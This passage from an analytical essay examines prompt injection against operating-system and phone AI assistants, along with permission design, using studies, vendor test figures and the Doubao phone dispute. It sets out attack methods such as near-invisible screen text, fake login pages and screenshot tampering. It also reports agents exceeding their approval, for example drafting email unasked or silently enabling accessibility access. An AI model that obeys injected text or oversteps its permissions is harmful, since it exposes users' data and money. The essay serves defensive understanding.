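Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction. The email is an indirect injection, because its text reaches the assistant inside material that the assistant is handling for someone else. In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term for a user's attempt to override the instructions of the company that built the product. Direct injection matters less on a user's own computer, where they already have the right to delete their files, than on one that a school or an employer manages.

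In a jailbreak, the user wants help that the developer trained the model to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon, and words the request to get the model to comply. An injected instruction is often for an ordinary action, such as forwarding an email, which a useful assistant must be able to do. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection against these instructions, because the only thing wrong with the action is who asked for it.

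Ordinary malware is code that the processor executes. The email contains no such code, so a text editor can display it safely, and antivirus software that looks for malicious code finds nothing. When the assistant forwards the messages, the kernel receives the same system calls as it would if the user had asked the assistant to forward them.

### How a kernel handles hostile input

The kernel also takes input from programs it has no reason to trust. When a file manager calls `unlink` to delete a file, it passes one argument, the memory address of the file's path. The call's definition fixes what that argument means before the kernel reads it. The kernel checks that the address lies in memory the program may use, copies the text up to the first zero byte, and returns an error if the path is too long (the limit on Linux is 4,096 bytes). Slashes separate the folders in the path, and one or two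 dots standing alone refer to the current folder or the one above it. All other text is part of a name, so if a file is called `ignore the user and delete everything.png`, the kernel deletes only that file.

None of these checks depends on what the text means. The program selects the operation by putting a number in a processor register, and no wording in the path can change that number. The argument checks in IntentOS work on the same principle.

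Kernel programmers sometimes forget to check the length of an input. A long input can then overwrite neighbouring memory, which is called a buffer overflow, and in the worst case the processor runs the attacker's data as code. Each such bug has a definite cause, and adding the missing check fixes the bug. Processors provide another barrier by refusing to execute memory that the kernel has marked as data.

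### SQL injection and its cure

Databases once had a widespread problem that looks much like prompt injection. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A badly written website might look up a customer by pasting whatever the visitor types into the text of a query:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Anna'`

The name O'Brien breaks this query because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and tries to parse the rest as SQL. A malicious visitor can put working SQL after the apostrophe, and the database will run it.

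Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?` and supplies the name separately. The database takes the query's structure from that statement alone and treats the name as text to compare, whatever characters it contains.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and that the flaw is now rare in websites. He warns security engineers not to expect the same outcome for prompt injection.

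### Why the cure doesn't carry over

The software around a model labels its input with markers that show where the developer's instructions end, where the user's request begins and which text came from a tool. It can also stop an email from containing a genuine marker. This resembles a parameterised query, except that a database handles the query and its values with different code, while a model puts everything through the same layers. David C writes that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". When the model computes that token, it can draw on the attention keys and values of any earlier token, including those from a stranger's email. The markers are also tokens, and training can make them strongly influence the result, but no mechanism forces the model to respect them.

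A stricter separation of data from instructions would conflict with what an assistant is for. A database can store a customer's name without understanding it, but an assistant has to interpret an email to summarize it, and emails are full of instructions, such as "bring your passport on Tuesday", "reply by Friday" or "use our new account number from now on". The first belongs in the user's calendar, while the last may be fraud. Sometimes the user wants the assistant to follow instructions in an email. If she says "send the accountant whatever he asks for", his email becomes a legitimate source of instructions for that one task. Whether a sentence counts as data or as an instruction depends on what the user meant, which no check of type or length can establish.

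Software can keep some data away from the model entirely. IntentOS does this with file names, so a hostile name cannot affect the plan. This is about as close as a system with a language model comes to a parameterised query. It works because the steps for copying a file don't depend on the file's name. An agent that has to pick out last month's screenshots can't use this method, because it needs to read the names.

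David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. He prefers to treat the model as a confusable deputy, a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority, and to limit the damage. He shows that the model's design can't guarantee resistance to prompt injection, but a model that processes all text in the same way can still learn to ignore most instructions in emails. Only experiments can measure how often attacks succeed.

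### Where strangers' text gets in

The user types or pastes much of what a chatbot in a browser tab reads. An assistant built into the operating system reads what the device stores and displays, much of which other people wrote.

| Channel | Who can put text there | Why the user may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| File names | Anyone who sends an attachment or an archive | File managers cut off long names |
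| File contents | The author of any document the user saves | Text can be hidden, tiny or on page 200 |
| Emails and messages | Anyone with the address or phone number | The assistant may read them first |
| Notifications | Installed apps, and people who send messages through them | They disappear quickly |
| Screen pixels | Websites, advertisers, anyone who sends a picture | Some text is too faint for people to see |
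| Other apps' windows | The developers of those apps | A fake dialog can look like a real one |
| Clipboard | A website, when the user presses its "copy" button | The copied text can differ from the text on the page |
| Logs | Anyone whose input a program records, such as a visitor to a website | Few people read logs |

*MobileProbe* (2026), a framework for testing phone agents, lists several routes that earlier researchers used: emails and messages, notifications, and fake dialogs in repackaged apps. Third parties can use all of them within Android's default permissions.

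*Not an A11y* (2026) examines another channel for injections, Android's accessibility tree. The tree is a structured description of the screen that Android supplies to screen readers for blind people, and some agents read it too. It can include labels that never appear on the display. *Not an A11y* reports that most evaluations of defences had assumed that injections arrive in documents, web pages or tool results. Their results may therefore not hold for the accessibility tree.

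File permissions don't solve the problem, because they record who owns a file, not who wrote the words in it. A PDF that the user downloads from a stranger's website belongs to her account, just like her own letters. Windows can mark a downloaded file as coming from the internet, but the model has no access to that mark unless the software adds it to the context, where it is just more text that the model may ignore.

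### The July 2026 study of phone agents

*(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on five open-source phone agents: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. In each, a program on a PC controls an Android phone through a connection meant for software developers. The program takes a screenshot, sends it to a model that can read images, and carries out the tap or typing the model chooses.

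The researchers assumed that the user had already installed a malicious app that had no administrator rights. They used two unmodified phones, a Google Pixel 4 and a Motorola Moto G100, and ran each attack 20 times per agent. All five agents were vulnerable to at least six of the seven attacks.

| What the attack did | Result |
|---|---|
| Showed text too faint for people to see | Six models read it in 18 to 20 of 20 trials |
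| Put text in parts of the image that the physical screen cuts off | All five agents read it |
| Displayed a fake login page | All five agents entered the user's credentials, 20 times out of 20 |
| Altered the screenshot before the agent collected it | Worked on four agents, 19 or 20 times out of 20 |
| Intercepted text that the agent sent to the phone's keyboard | Worked on three agents, 20 times out of 20 |
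| Recorded typed text through Android's accessibility service | Worked on all five agents, 20 times out of 20 |
| Ran a command on the PC controlling the phone | Worked on four agents, 20 times out of 20 |

The models that read the faint text included GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The text was as little as 2% opaque, and Zhang and colleagues put the usual limit of human detection at about 5%. These counts don't show whether an agent would obey hidden text, because the test phrase, "This is a line of text", contained no instruction. The better evidence of obedience is a single demonstration in which AppAgent acted on planted messages during a routine task and eventually ran a harmless command on the PC.

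Some of the other attacks succeed because of ordinary programming flaws, which developers can fix without changing the model. The Hacker News notes that MobA already avoids storing screenshots where another app can alter them, and Open-AutoGLM already builds its commands safely. The difference between human and machine vision is harder to remove. Zhang and colleagues suggest raising the contrast of screenshots before the model reads them, but expect this to help only partly. They found no simple and effective software fix for text in the parts of the image that the screen cuts off.

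This difference also weakens human supervision, because even a user who watches the phone carefully sees a normal screen, while the image the model reads contains an extra sentence. Open-AutoGLM asks for confirmation before sensitive actions, but the model decides which actions are sensitive based on the manipulated image.

The study covers developer tools. Zhang and colleagues did not test iPhones or the assistants that manufacturers build into their phones, such as Samsung's Bixby, which have different permissions. Most of the attacks require the victim to have the malicious app installed, the developer connection switched on and an agent in the middle of a task. Zhang told The Hacker News that the team had no evidence of anyone using the techniques outside a controlled setting. The researchers also suggest that an attacker could do without the malicious app by hiding text in a picture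 and sending it as a message, but they did not measure how well that works.

### Training models to resist, and detecting attacks

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by their source, with the developer's above the user's and the user's above anything in a web page or a tool's result. OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini this way, and its score on one test of conflicts between system and user instructions rose from 0.84 to 0.95. The training also lowered a measure of how much people liked the model's answers, from 0.46 to 0.40.

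OpenAI also trained a model, GPT-Red, to write injections, then used them to train GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI continued this approach with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of direct ones. These tests also rely on GPT-Red, so they are weaker evidence of resistance to attackers who use other methods.

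The security company Gray Swan has a benchmark built from public competitions in which people try to write injections that work on leading models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of competition. The researchers come from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and the British and American government institutes for AI security and standards. Gray Swan keeps the attacks that work on several models and tries them on new ones, in scenarios that include data theft, data destruction and unauthorized payments.

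With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one successful attack was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. The companies' set-ups differed somewhat, but there has been real progress. Fable 5.1 did worst in scenarios where it operated a graphical interface, which are the closest to a system assistant's work, with 4.1% at 15 attempts.

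Such rates depend on which attacks the testers include. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave a 15-attempt rate of 2.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's September document gives 4.8% for the same model. The reported benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks between the two publications, which probably explains most of the rise.

A detector, usually a model or classifier separate from the main model, examines incoming text and flags anything that looks like an injection. Microsoft's Defender security products include such detectors for companies' AI applications. Anthropic checks tool results before its model acts on them, and in a setting called auto mode, a second classifier can also block dangerous tool calls. In a browser test with 110 scenarios and 10 attempts at each, 2.64% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded without these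 protections and none succeeded with them.

That is a strong result, and The Decoder interpreted a similar one for Opus 5 as a possible solution for browsers. But even if the 1,100 attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, zero successes would only show with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 0.27%. David C is wary of filters that search for known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly, and of any product whose maker claims to stop prompt injection completely. In Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker that had practised on the 40 scenarios succeeded at least once in 36 of them, even with detectors on. However, its successes against Fable 5.1 came through an older model that takes over some requests.

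The published rates also apply only to the models tested. On a PC that uses both local and cloud models, a low rate for the cloud model is no evidence about the local one. Size is a poor guide to resistance, since the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 often resisted attacks better than larger models in Anthropic's tests. Companies therefore have to test each model that might read untrusted text.

### A low rate and many attempts

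An attack that rarely works is likely to succeed at least once if the attacker can repeat it enough times. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success passes 50% at 139 attempts and reaches about 99% at 1,000 (1 - 0.995^1,000).

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
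| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A thousand attempts may take little effort. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. At a 0.5% success rate, about five of those users would lose their messages on average.

This calculation can overstate the danger to a single target because attempts are often not independent. In 2,800 attempts across 14 scenarios to take control of Opus 5 through a graphical interface, five succeeded. If those successes had been independent, they would have been spread over about four scenarios, but all five occurred in the same one. A given attacker may therefore succeed repeatedly on some tasks and almost never on others.

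Defenders also have advantages that a benchmark leaves out. Attackers usually don't know the exact set-up they are attacking, and repeated attempts give the defender more chances to notice. David C therefore recommends logging failed tool calls, which an attacker is likely to cause while refining an injection.

Real attacks also seem to be uncommon so far. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* describes the threat as still mostly theoretical, in that its best-known examples are research demonstrations. It also cites a Google study from April 2026 that found injections on public web pages, ranging from pranks to attempted data theft, and a 32% rise in malicious ones between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of the harmful incidents that the Texas A&M team collected involved no attacker. Attacks may become more common as more people give assistants access to their email and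 bank accounts, because attackers will have more to gain.

A model that resists 99.8% of injections may be good enough for summarizing newsletters, just as a spam filter is acceptable even if it misses some messages. But a kernel that let one program read another's memory in 0.2% of attempts would be unacceptable, because an attacker could keep running the program until it succeeded. How much the remaining risk matters depends on what the assistant can do after it reads an injected instruction. David C suggests assuming the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the assistant's tools.

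## Permissions: whose authority the model acts with

How much an attacker can do with an assistant's tools depends on the tools' permissions. The usual rule for setting permissions is least privilege, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes as giving every program and every user "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The rule limits the damage from mistakes as well as attacks. For example, a calculator without access to files can't delete any, even if its code has bugs.

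### Authority inherited from the user's session

Desktop systems have never followed this rule closely. The programs a user opens normally inherit her account's authority, so a game or an agent can delete her photographs as easily as the file manager can. Similarly, once she has logged in to her bank's website, the bank's server treats requests from that session as hers.

The developer of a conventional program at least knows what it does and can request permissions to match. Nobody knows in advance what a user will ask a system assistant to do. If P(t) is the set of permissions that task t needs, least privilege would give the assistant only P(t) while it works on t. An assistant with fixed permissions needs everything that any of its tasks might require:

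fixed permissions = P(t₁) ∪ P(t₂) ∪ … ∪ P(tₙ)

The symbol ∪ means that the sets are combined, so a new feature can enlarge the result but never shrink it. Setting an alarm requires only the clock, yet the assistant that sets it may also be able to read messages and spend money.

Granting permissions separately for each task avoids the excess but requires working out P(t). *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems for agents, five of which predict the permissions from context, such as the user's request. An attacker can't influence a prediction made before the agent reads any outside text. Predicting that early works for "delete last month's screenshots" but not for "send the accountant whatever he asks for", because the system can't tell which documents the task needs until the agent has read the accountant's email, which someone else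 may have forged.

### Hardy's compiler

A program can also misuse authority that it legitimately needs. The standard example is in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler stored in a directory called SYSX, and they could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its use in a file there called STAT, so the company had given it permission to write any file in SYSX. The directory also contained the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. One customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the debugging file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX.

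The customer could not have written to BILL directly. The compiler was a confused deputy, because it acted for the customer with both the customer's authority and its own permission for SYSX, and could not specify which authority to use.

Hardy explains why the obvious fixes failed. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to every file in SYSX, because some customers might legitimately need to write there. A special check for BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. The rules for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

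Hardy's solution was capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may access a particular object. The compiler would hold one capability for STAT, and a customer who wanted debugging output would supply another for the output file. The customer has no capability for BILL, so he could not pass one to the compiler. A photo picker on a phone works much like this. The user selects one picture, and the app gets access to that picture but not the rest.

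A system assistant is also a deputy with several sources of authority: the user's account, the user's open sessions in other apps, and whatever the manufacturer has added. A stranger's email plays the role that the customer's file name played for the compiler. But capabilities protect an assistant less well than a compiler. The compiler's code is fixed, so the line that writes statistics always uses the capability for STAT. In an agent, the model chooses which authority to use for each tool call, and the email can influence that choice. An assistant that holds one capability to read the inbox and another to send mail can still forward the inbox to an attacker.

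Capabilities reduce what the assistant can access. For the screenshot request, the user could give the assistant a capability for her Pictures folder. A misled assistant could then do nothing to her tax returns, but it could still delete the photograph of her passport in that folder.

### The Doubao phone

On 1 December 2025, ByteDance released a preview of an assistant based on its Doubao model to developers and industry professionals, on ZTE's Nubia M153 phone. According to *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025), the assistant could book services, place orders and answer messages across apps in response to spoken commands. To do this, it used INJECT_EVENTS, an Android permission that manufacturers normally keep for their own system components.

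When a user touches a phone's screen, Android passes the touch to the app whose window is there. An ordinary app can generate touches only for its own windows, but a program with the INJECT_EVENTS permission can send touches and key presses to any app. Experts quoted by Li, Lv and Zheng say the permission also allows a program to read the screen. Android actually controls screen capture through other permissions, but a manufacturer can grant those to its assistant as well. ByteDance could not have obtained INJECT_EVENTS by publishing an app in a store, so it needed ZTE's cooperation.

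An app receives each touch as a record of its position, time, pressure and a few similar details. When the assistant injects a touch, it supplies those values, and the app has no sensor of its own to check them against. The app's server then receives a request from the user's usual phone, in a session the user opened. Sacks (2026) reports in *China’s Agentic AI Controversy* that banks could not tell the agent's actions from the user's. Apps can still look for indirect signs, such as taps at unnaturally regular intervals or a phone model known to include the assistant.

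Several apps reacted within days. WeChat, the messaging and payment app that most people in China depend on, logged users out with a warning about an abnormal login environment. WeChat denied taking deliberate action and suggested that the phone had triggered its security controls. Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told users of their apps to switch the assistant off. Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and its payment service Alipay also blocked the phone.

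ByteDance replied that it used the permission only with the user's explicit consent, and that the assistant would not make payments or verify identity on the user's behalf. On 5 December it removed the assistant's ability to operate banking and payment apps. ChinaZ's *豆包手机助手调整AI操作手机能力* reports that ByteDance also restricted the assistant in some competitive games and stopped it from collecting rewards that apps offer to human users.

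The consumer version appeared on 14 September 2026, and the first phone to include it, Nubia's NaviX Ultra, went on sale two days later. A fingerprint button on the phone lets the user give the assistant a task without unlocking the phone separately. Global Times reports that the assistant's ability to operate other apps was still in beta and used both simulated taps and tools that the assistant supports.

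With this version ByteDance introduced a set of rules for app makers, which etnet's *豆包手機助手發布消費者版本，首款新機9月16日發售* calls the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP) in English. World Journal's *不願讓AI操作 逾150款App拒絕接入豆包手機* misspells the acronym as SEAP. An app maker can refuse automation entirely or forbid specific actions, such as reading sensitive pages, simulating input, or posting and deleting content.

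According to 萬, in *字節豆包手機推AI自動操作App 微信、淘寶等155款應用拒接入*, the assistant would in principle leave an app alone for 30 days unless its maker had agreed. After that, from 14 October, ByteDance would treat a maker's silence as permission and gradually let the assistant operate apps whose makers had not refused, depending on the apps' level of risk. The developer of a small diary app may never have heard of SAEP, whereas Tencent, which owns WeChat, has lawyers who follow such announcements.

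By 14 October, 155 apps had refused. Lianhe Zaobao's *豆包手机助手主动限制AI对金融类应用的操作能力* counts 66 from Tencent and its affiliates and 23 from Alibaba's group. Banks, telephone companies and the rival AI services DeepSeek and Kimi were also on the list. A week later the list had grown to 166 apps, and ByteDance announced limits on the assistant across financial apps, including those for banking, payments, trusts and lending. The limits largely repeated its decision of the previous December but now also covered the consumer phone.

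### Security objections and commercial ones

The companies that blocked the phone had both security and commercial reasons. An objection is commercial if it would still apply to an assistant that never made mistakes and that no attacker could mislead.

By that standard, the banks' objections are mainly about security. An assistant that reads the screen can see verification codes and private notifications, and a mistaken transfer or share trade may be impossible to reverse. Banks' fraud checks also rely partly on how a customer normally behaves, so they become less useful if software acts for the customer.

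Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, objected instead to recording users' screens and sending them to the cloud. World Journal's *騰訊、字節交火…馬化騰稱旗幟鮮明反對豆包手機操作模式* quotes him in January 2026 as calling this extremely unsafe and irresponsible. The assistant uploads an image of the screen at each step of a task that requires planning, according to an industry expert whom Sacks cites. ByteDance answered that it encrypts the data in transit, doesn't store screen content on its servers and doesn't train models on it.

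If ByteDance keeps that promise, a later break-in at its servers would reveal much less. But the images still leave the phone, and they can include messages from friends who never agreed to this. Sacks also describes a widely shared video in which a user found that the bank balance visible on their Doubao phone appeared on their other devices logged in to Doubao. The video doesn't establish where the data was stored, but it explains why a general assurance didn't satisfy people.

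Some critics published videos in which a malicious email or text message misled the assistant. In February 2026, ByteDance accused them of exaggerating the risk and said it had received no detailed report of a flaw. According to etnet's *網傳豆包手機助手涉安全漏洞*, ByteDance also argued that the attack worked only if the user asked the assistant to look at the message. This is weak reassurance, because reading messages is something the assistant routinely does. ByteDance said it had also strengthened its protection against the methods shown.

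The commercial objection concerns advertising. Shops pay platforms such as Taobao to appear prominently in search results. If the assistant searches, compares prices and opens the order page, the customer may never see those results, and the assistant's maker gains influence over what the customer buys. Sing Tao Headline's *豆包AI手机走红 掀「系统控制权」争夺战* (2025) reports that Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, made this argument within days of the launch. ByteDance runs its own shopping and advertising businesses, so Taobao would be admitting a competitor.

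Tencent's conduct fits both explanations. In June 2026 it began letting developers of the small programs inside WeChat connect them to AI, and it has been working with phone makers such as Honor on authorized access to some of WeChat's functions. Tencent evidently accepts assistants that use an interface it controls, which lets it check their requests and keep its relationship with the customer. The banks' refusals are better evidence of a real security concern, since banks earn little from showing advertisements to their customers.

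Security controls can also block users who have done nothing unusual. In September 2026, people playing Tencent's game Honor of Kings on the NaviX Ultra were disconnected. World Journal's *搭載豆包手機助手 NaviX Ultra玩「王者榮耀」遭無預警封號 官方致歉* describes a reporter who was banned for one minute for using a "third-party assistance tool", although the phone's automation was switched off. ByteDance said that the assistant had not interacted with the game, and Tencent was investigating. If ByteDance is right, the game was probably reacting to the phone itself. Apps may adopt such crude checks when they can't identify individual taps.

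### Declared functions instead of taps

An app can also offer an assistant a list of functions to call. A photo app might declare `delete_photos`, which takes a list of pictures, and a taxi app might declare `book_ride`, which takes a destination. The assistant calls the function by name, and the app's own code performs the action.

Android's version of this is called AppFunctions. According to The Geek, an assistant needs a system permission, EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS, to call other apps' functions. In September 2026 Google was limiting access to its own software and a small group of Gemini testers. Other developers could apply to join an early programme, and ordinary users couldn't see the permission in their settings. Google wants to settle the restrictions before assistants get broad access. The caution is sensible, but for now Google also decides which competitors may take part.

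Chinese companies have gone further with agreed interfaces. Alibaba's Qwen assistant can compare prices, book hotels and order food through Alibaba's own apps, including Taobao and Alipay. StepFun's STEPX Neo relies on agreements with nearly 100 businesses. UDN's *陸AI代理熱…引爆平台生態戰 App廣告曝光、支付入口等恐被「架空」* reports that Qwen keeps a complete log of its operations and that STEPX Neo concentrates on less sensitive services such as tickets and travel. ByteDance's newer assistant Xiaodou, which opened for public testing on 24 November 2026, also uses this method. It connects to services including Baidu's file storage and the map app Amap, according to UDN's *字節跳動推出小豆搶奪個人AI入口*.

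| | Simulated taps | Declared functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Almost any app with a screen, with no work by its developer | Only the apps and actions that developers offer |
| Record | Screenshots and tap positions, which someone has to interpret | The name of each function and the values passed to it |
| Consent | The user's. The app maker's counts only if the assistant's maker respects it | The user's and the app maker's |
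| After a redesign | A moved button may cause a wrong tap | The call keeps working if the function stays the same |

The record matters for safety as well as for later investigations. Android can't determine from a tap's position whether it will enlarge a photograph or delete it. A call to `delete_photos` with forty names specifies both the action and the number of photographs, so the system could require confirmation for any deletion of more than ten. The app can also apply its own rules, such as moving the photographs to a bin whenever an assistant makes the call.

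Declared functions don't prevent the confused deputy problem, because the model still chooses which ones to call. They also depend on developers describing them honestly and accurately. And they reach far fewer apps, since a company that earns money when people look at its screens has little reason to offer a function that lets them skip those screens.

Some manufacturers will probably combine access granted by apps with simulated taps. Sacks describes Samsung's Galaxy S26 as mainly using access granted by 200 leading apps, with a fallback under development that reads the screen and taps. The fallback would bring back most of the problems of simulated taps whenever an app maker hadn't agreed to a function, unless Samsung also respected refusals.

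Assistants built without a phone manufacturer's help have used Android's accessibility services, which let software read the screen and press buttons. Sacks cites a Chinese study of six phones with AI agents, in which agents switched on accessibility access without notifying the user. Some switched it off after finishing a task, while others left it on after booking a taxi.

### Apple and access to the whole disk

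Since macOS 10.15, an app on a Mac has normally needed the user's consent to reach protected files, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. An app with a permission called Full Disk Access largely avoids these controls. Backup programs need it because they have to copy everything. Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* reports that agents such as OpenClaw and Meta's Muse often encourage users to grant it.

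Apple responded on 2 October 2026 with a developer news post, which No Film School's *Here's Why Apple is Issuing a Warning* reproduces in full. Apple says that some developers use Full Disk Access in ways that expose files, mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding it, and that in communication apps this can compromise the privacy of the people users communicate with. It expects the risk to grow substantially as agents become more capable and autonomous. It promises additional controls so that users can grant Full Disk Access only through "very explicit user action".

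Apple did not ban agents from having Full Disk Access, and the post doesn't accuse any company by name. TechRadar's *Apple will start limiting Mac disk access for developers* noted three days later that Apple had given no date for the change and had not yet altered the setting.

The post followed a dispute about Muse. Jason Aten, a technology columnist, wrote that Muse had read his messages although he had declined to connect them. Meta replied that access required both Full Disk Access and a separate connector for messages, and that both were "entirely opt-in". Heer (2026) writes in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* that the circumstances are still unclear, partly because Aten reported that the connector was on when he later checked the settings. A single switch for the whole disk makes such disputes more likely, because macOS can't distinguish the files a user meant to share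 from everything else.

Heer also objects to Apple's suggestion that Full Disk Access exists for backup software. He has granted it to disk utilities, a design program and the Mac's command-line terminal, and he worries that Apple might restrict these uses. It is hard to limit the permission to one program. For example, an agent started from the terminal can generally use the terminal's access.

Apple has already replaced some permission prompts with refusals. macOS 15 introduced a permission prompt for apps that try to open certain files belonging to another developer's apps. According to *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, the newest version blocks the attempt without a prompt. This spares users a decision they may not understand, but it can break a tool they chose to trust.

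Regulators may limit how far Apple can take this. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires large platforms to give competitors comparable access to important features, and SecureMac's *Apple and EU Regulators Clash Over AI Assistant Access and Privacy* (2026) reports that Apple considers broad access for rival assistants a danger to personal data. As with WeChat, the security argument also serves the company's commercial interest. A reasonable test of that argument would be whether Apple accepts the same limits for its own assistant, Siri.

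### Consent prompts

Apple, ByteDance and Meta all rely on the user's consent. A consent prompt can work well when the decision depends on something only the user knows. She can tell whether she wants to send $40 to her sister if the prompt shows the amount and the recipient. A command is harder for her to judge. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

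When a confirmation prompt lists forty pictures to delete, thumbnails would help the user more than file names. If the model writes the prompt, an email that misleads the model can also make the prompt misleading, so the software around the model should generate the prompt from the actual tool call.

Frequent prompts lead people to approve without reading, which researchers call approval fatigue. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of the 290 reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues studied. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 reports, and prompts that didn't explain the effect of an action played a part in 31, with some reports involving both problems. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 agent users, only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. The sample is tiny and came partly from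 university mailing lists, but the participants probably understand prompts better than most phone owners do.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a professional software background each supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected every action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions automatically. A third group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

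The rules protected people least. The share of excessive actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower for participants with rules than for those who judged each action, and 14.5 points lower than for the automatic reviewer. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was at work. Users in this group personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

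At four rules per person, the group must have had 35 people, who faced 245 excessive actions in total and let about 60% through. The difference between the groups implies that about 40% also got through when users had to judge every action. These figures don't predict how people behave with their own money. But in ordinary use, far fewer actions would be excessive than the 7 in 18 tested here, so people would almost always have good reason to approve and may become even less attentive. Yan compared three complete designs, so the experiment can't show which feature of the rules caused the difference.

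Rules in everyday language also require software that identifies what each tool does. Yan built a classifier for this based on Claude Sonnet 5 and tested it on 100 tools, deliberately including difficult ones. It agreed with human reviewers on a tool's main action 90% of the time and on the full set of action labels 69% of the time. If the classifier confidently labels a tool that deletes files as one that only reads them, the user's rule about deletion won't apply to that tool. The experiment with participants avoided this problem by using labels that Yan had checked beforehand.

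Asking users less often and limiting what each approval allows might work better. ConLeash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks*, remembers an approval and applies it only to later calls within the same limits. For example, a user could approve changes to one project folder without approving changes to her whole disk. ConLeash approved 41.9% of tool calls without asking again, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it to the usual prompts.

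Commercial agents offered less choice when Michael and Roesner examined five of them in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that its permissions covered, while its agent mode operated a remote browser for which users could not set permissions. Claude had a setting called "Needs approval", but it sometimes created an email draft without asking, apparently because a model had classified the request as implying permission. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, users could not use the app to withdraw an existing session's access to a folder. A user could therefore approve an action without knowing how much else she had allowed. These products change quickly, and the details may be different now.

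### Who is liable for an approved mistake

Lianhe Zaobao reports that China has no mature rules for dividing responsibility among the bank, the user and the technology company when an assistant loses someone's money. The phone maker may also share responsibility, since only it can grant a permission such as INJECT_EVENTS.

Suppose an assistant pays the wrong supplier. If the prompt accurately showed the payee and amount and the user approved it carelessly, she bears at least some of the blame. The case against her is much weaker if the prompt read "Pay invoice?" and left out the account number, or if the assistant paid a different account after she had approved. A court can also infer little from her approval if she approved dozens of other actions that day and the product's design depended on her doing so.

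A company can use the prompt as a defence in any of these cases. In the dispute over Muse, Meta answered that if Aten's messages had synchronized, he must have opted in. Checking that claim requires a record of what the screen displayed and which buttons he pressed. If the assistant simulates taps, the bank's log may contain only an ordinary payment from the customer's phone. A declared function can identify the assistant as the caller, and a log that also stores the exact text of the prompt would show what the user agreed to.

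The user's consent also doesn't settle whether an app maker has to accept an assistant. On the day the Doubao phone launched, a Chinese standards body published guidelines stating that agents must not bypass an app's verification by imitating the user. The body envisages authorization by both the user and the app, but acknowledges that a reliable system for this will take time. In the United States, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon's site for users. Perplexity argued that people have the right to choose their own AI tools.

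Chen Tianhao, a professor at Tsinghua University whom Sacks cites, recommends that an assistant stop before a high-risk action such as a payment and return control of the phone to the user. The user would then check the amount and authorize the payment in the bank's own app. The bank could apply its usual fraud checks, and its log would correctly show that she made the payment. She would lose some convenience, and she could still approve a payment to a fraudulent account if the assistant had already filled in the number.

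## Enforcement outside the model: what counts as a real boundary

A limit on an agent's permissions protects the user only if it still holds after a stranger's email has misled the model. Computer security has had a test for such limits since 1972.

### Anderson's reference monitor

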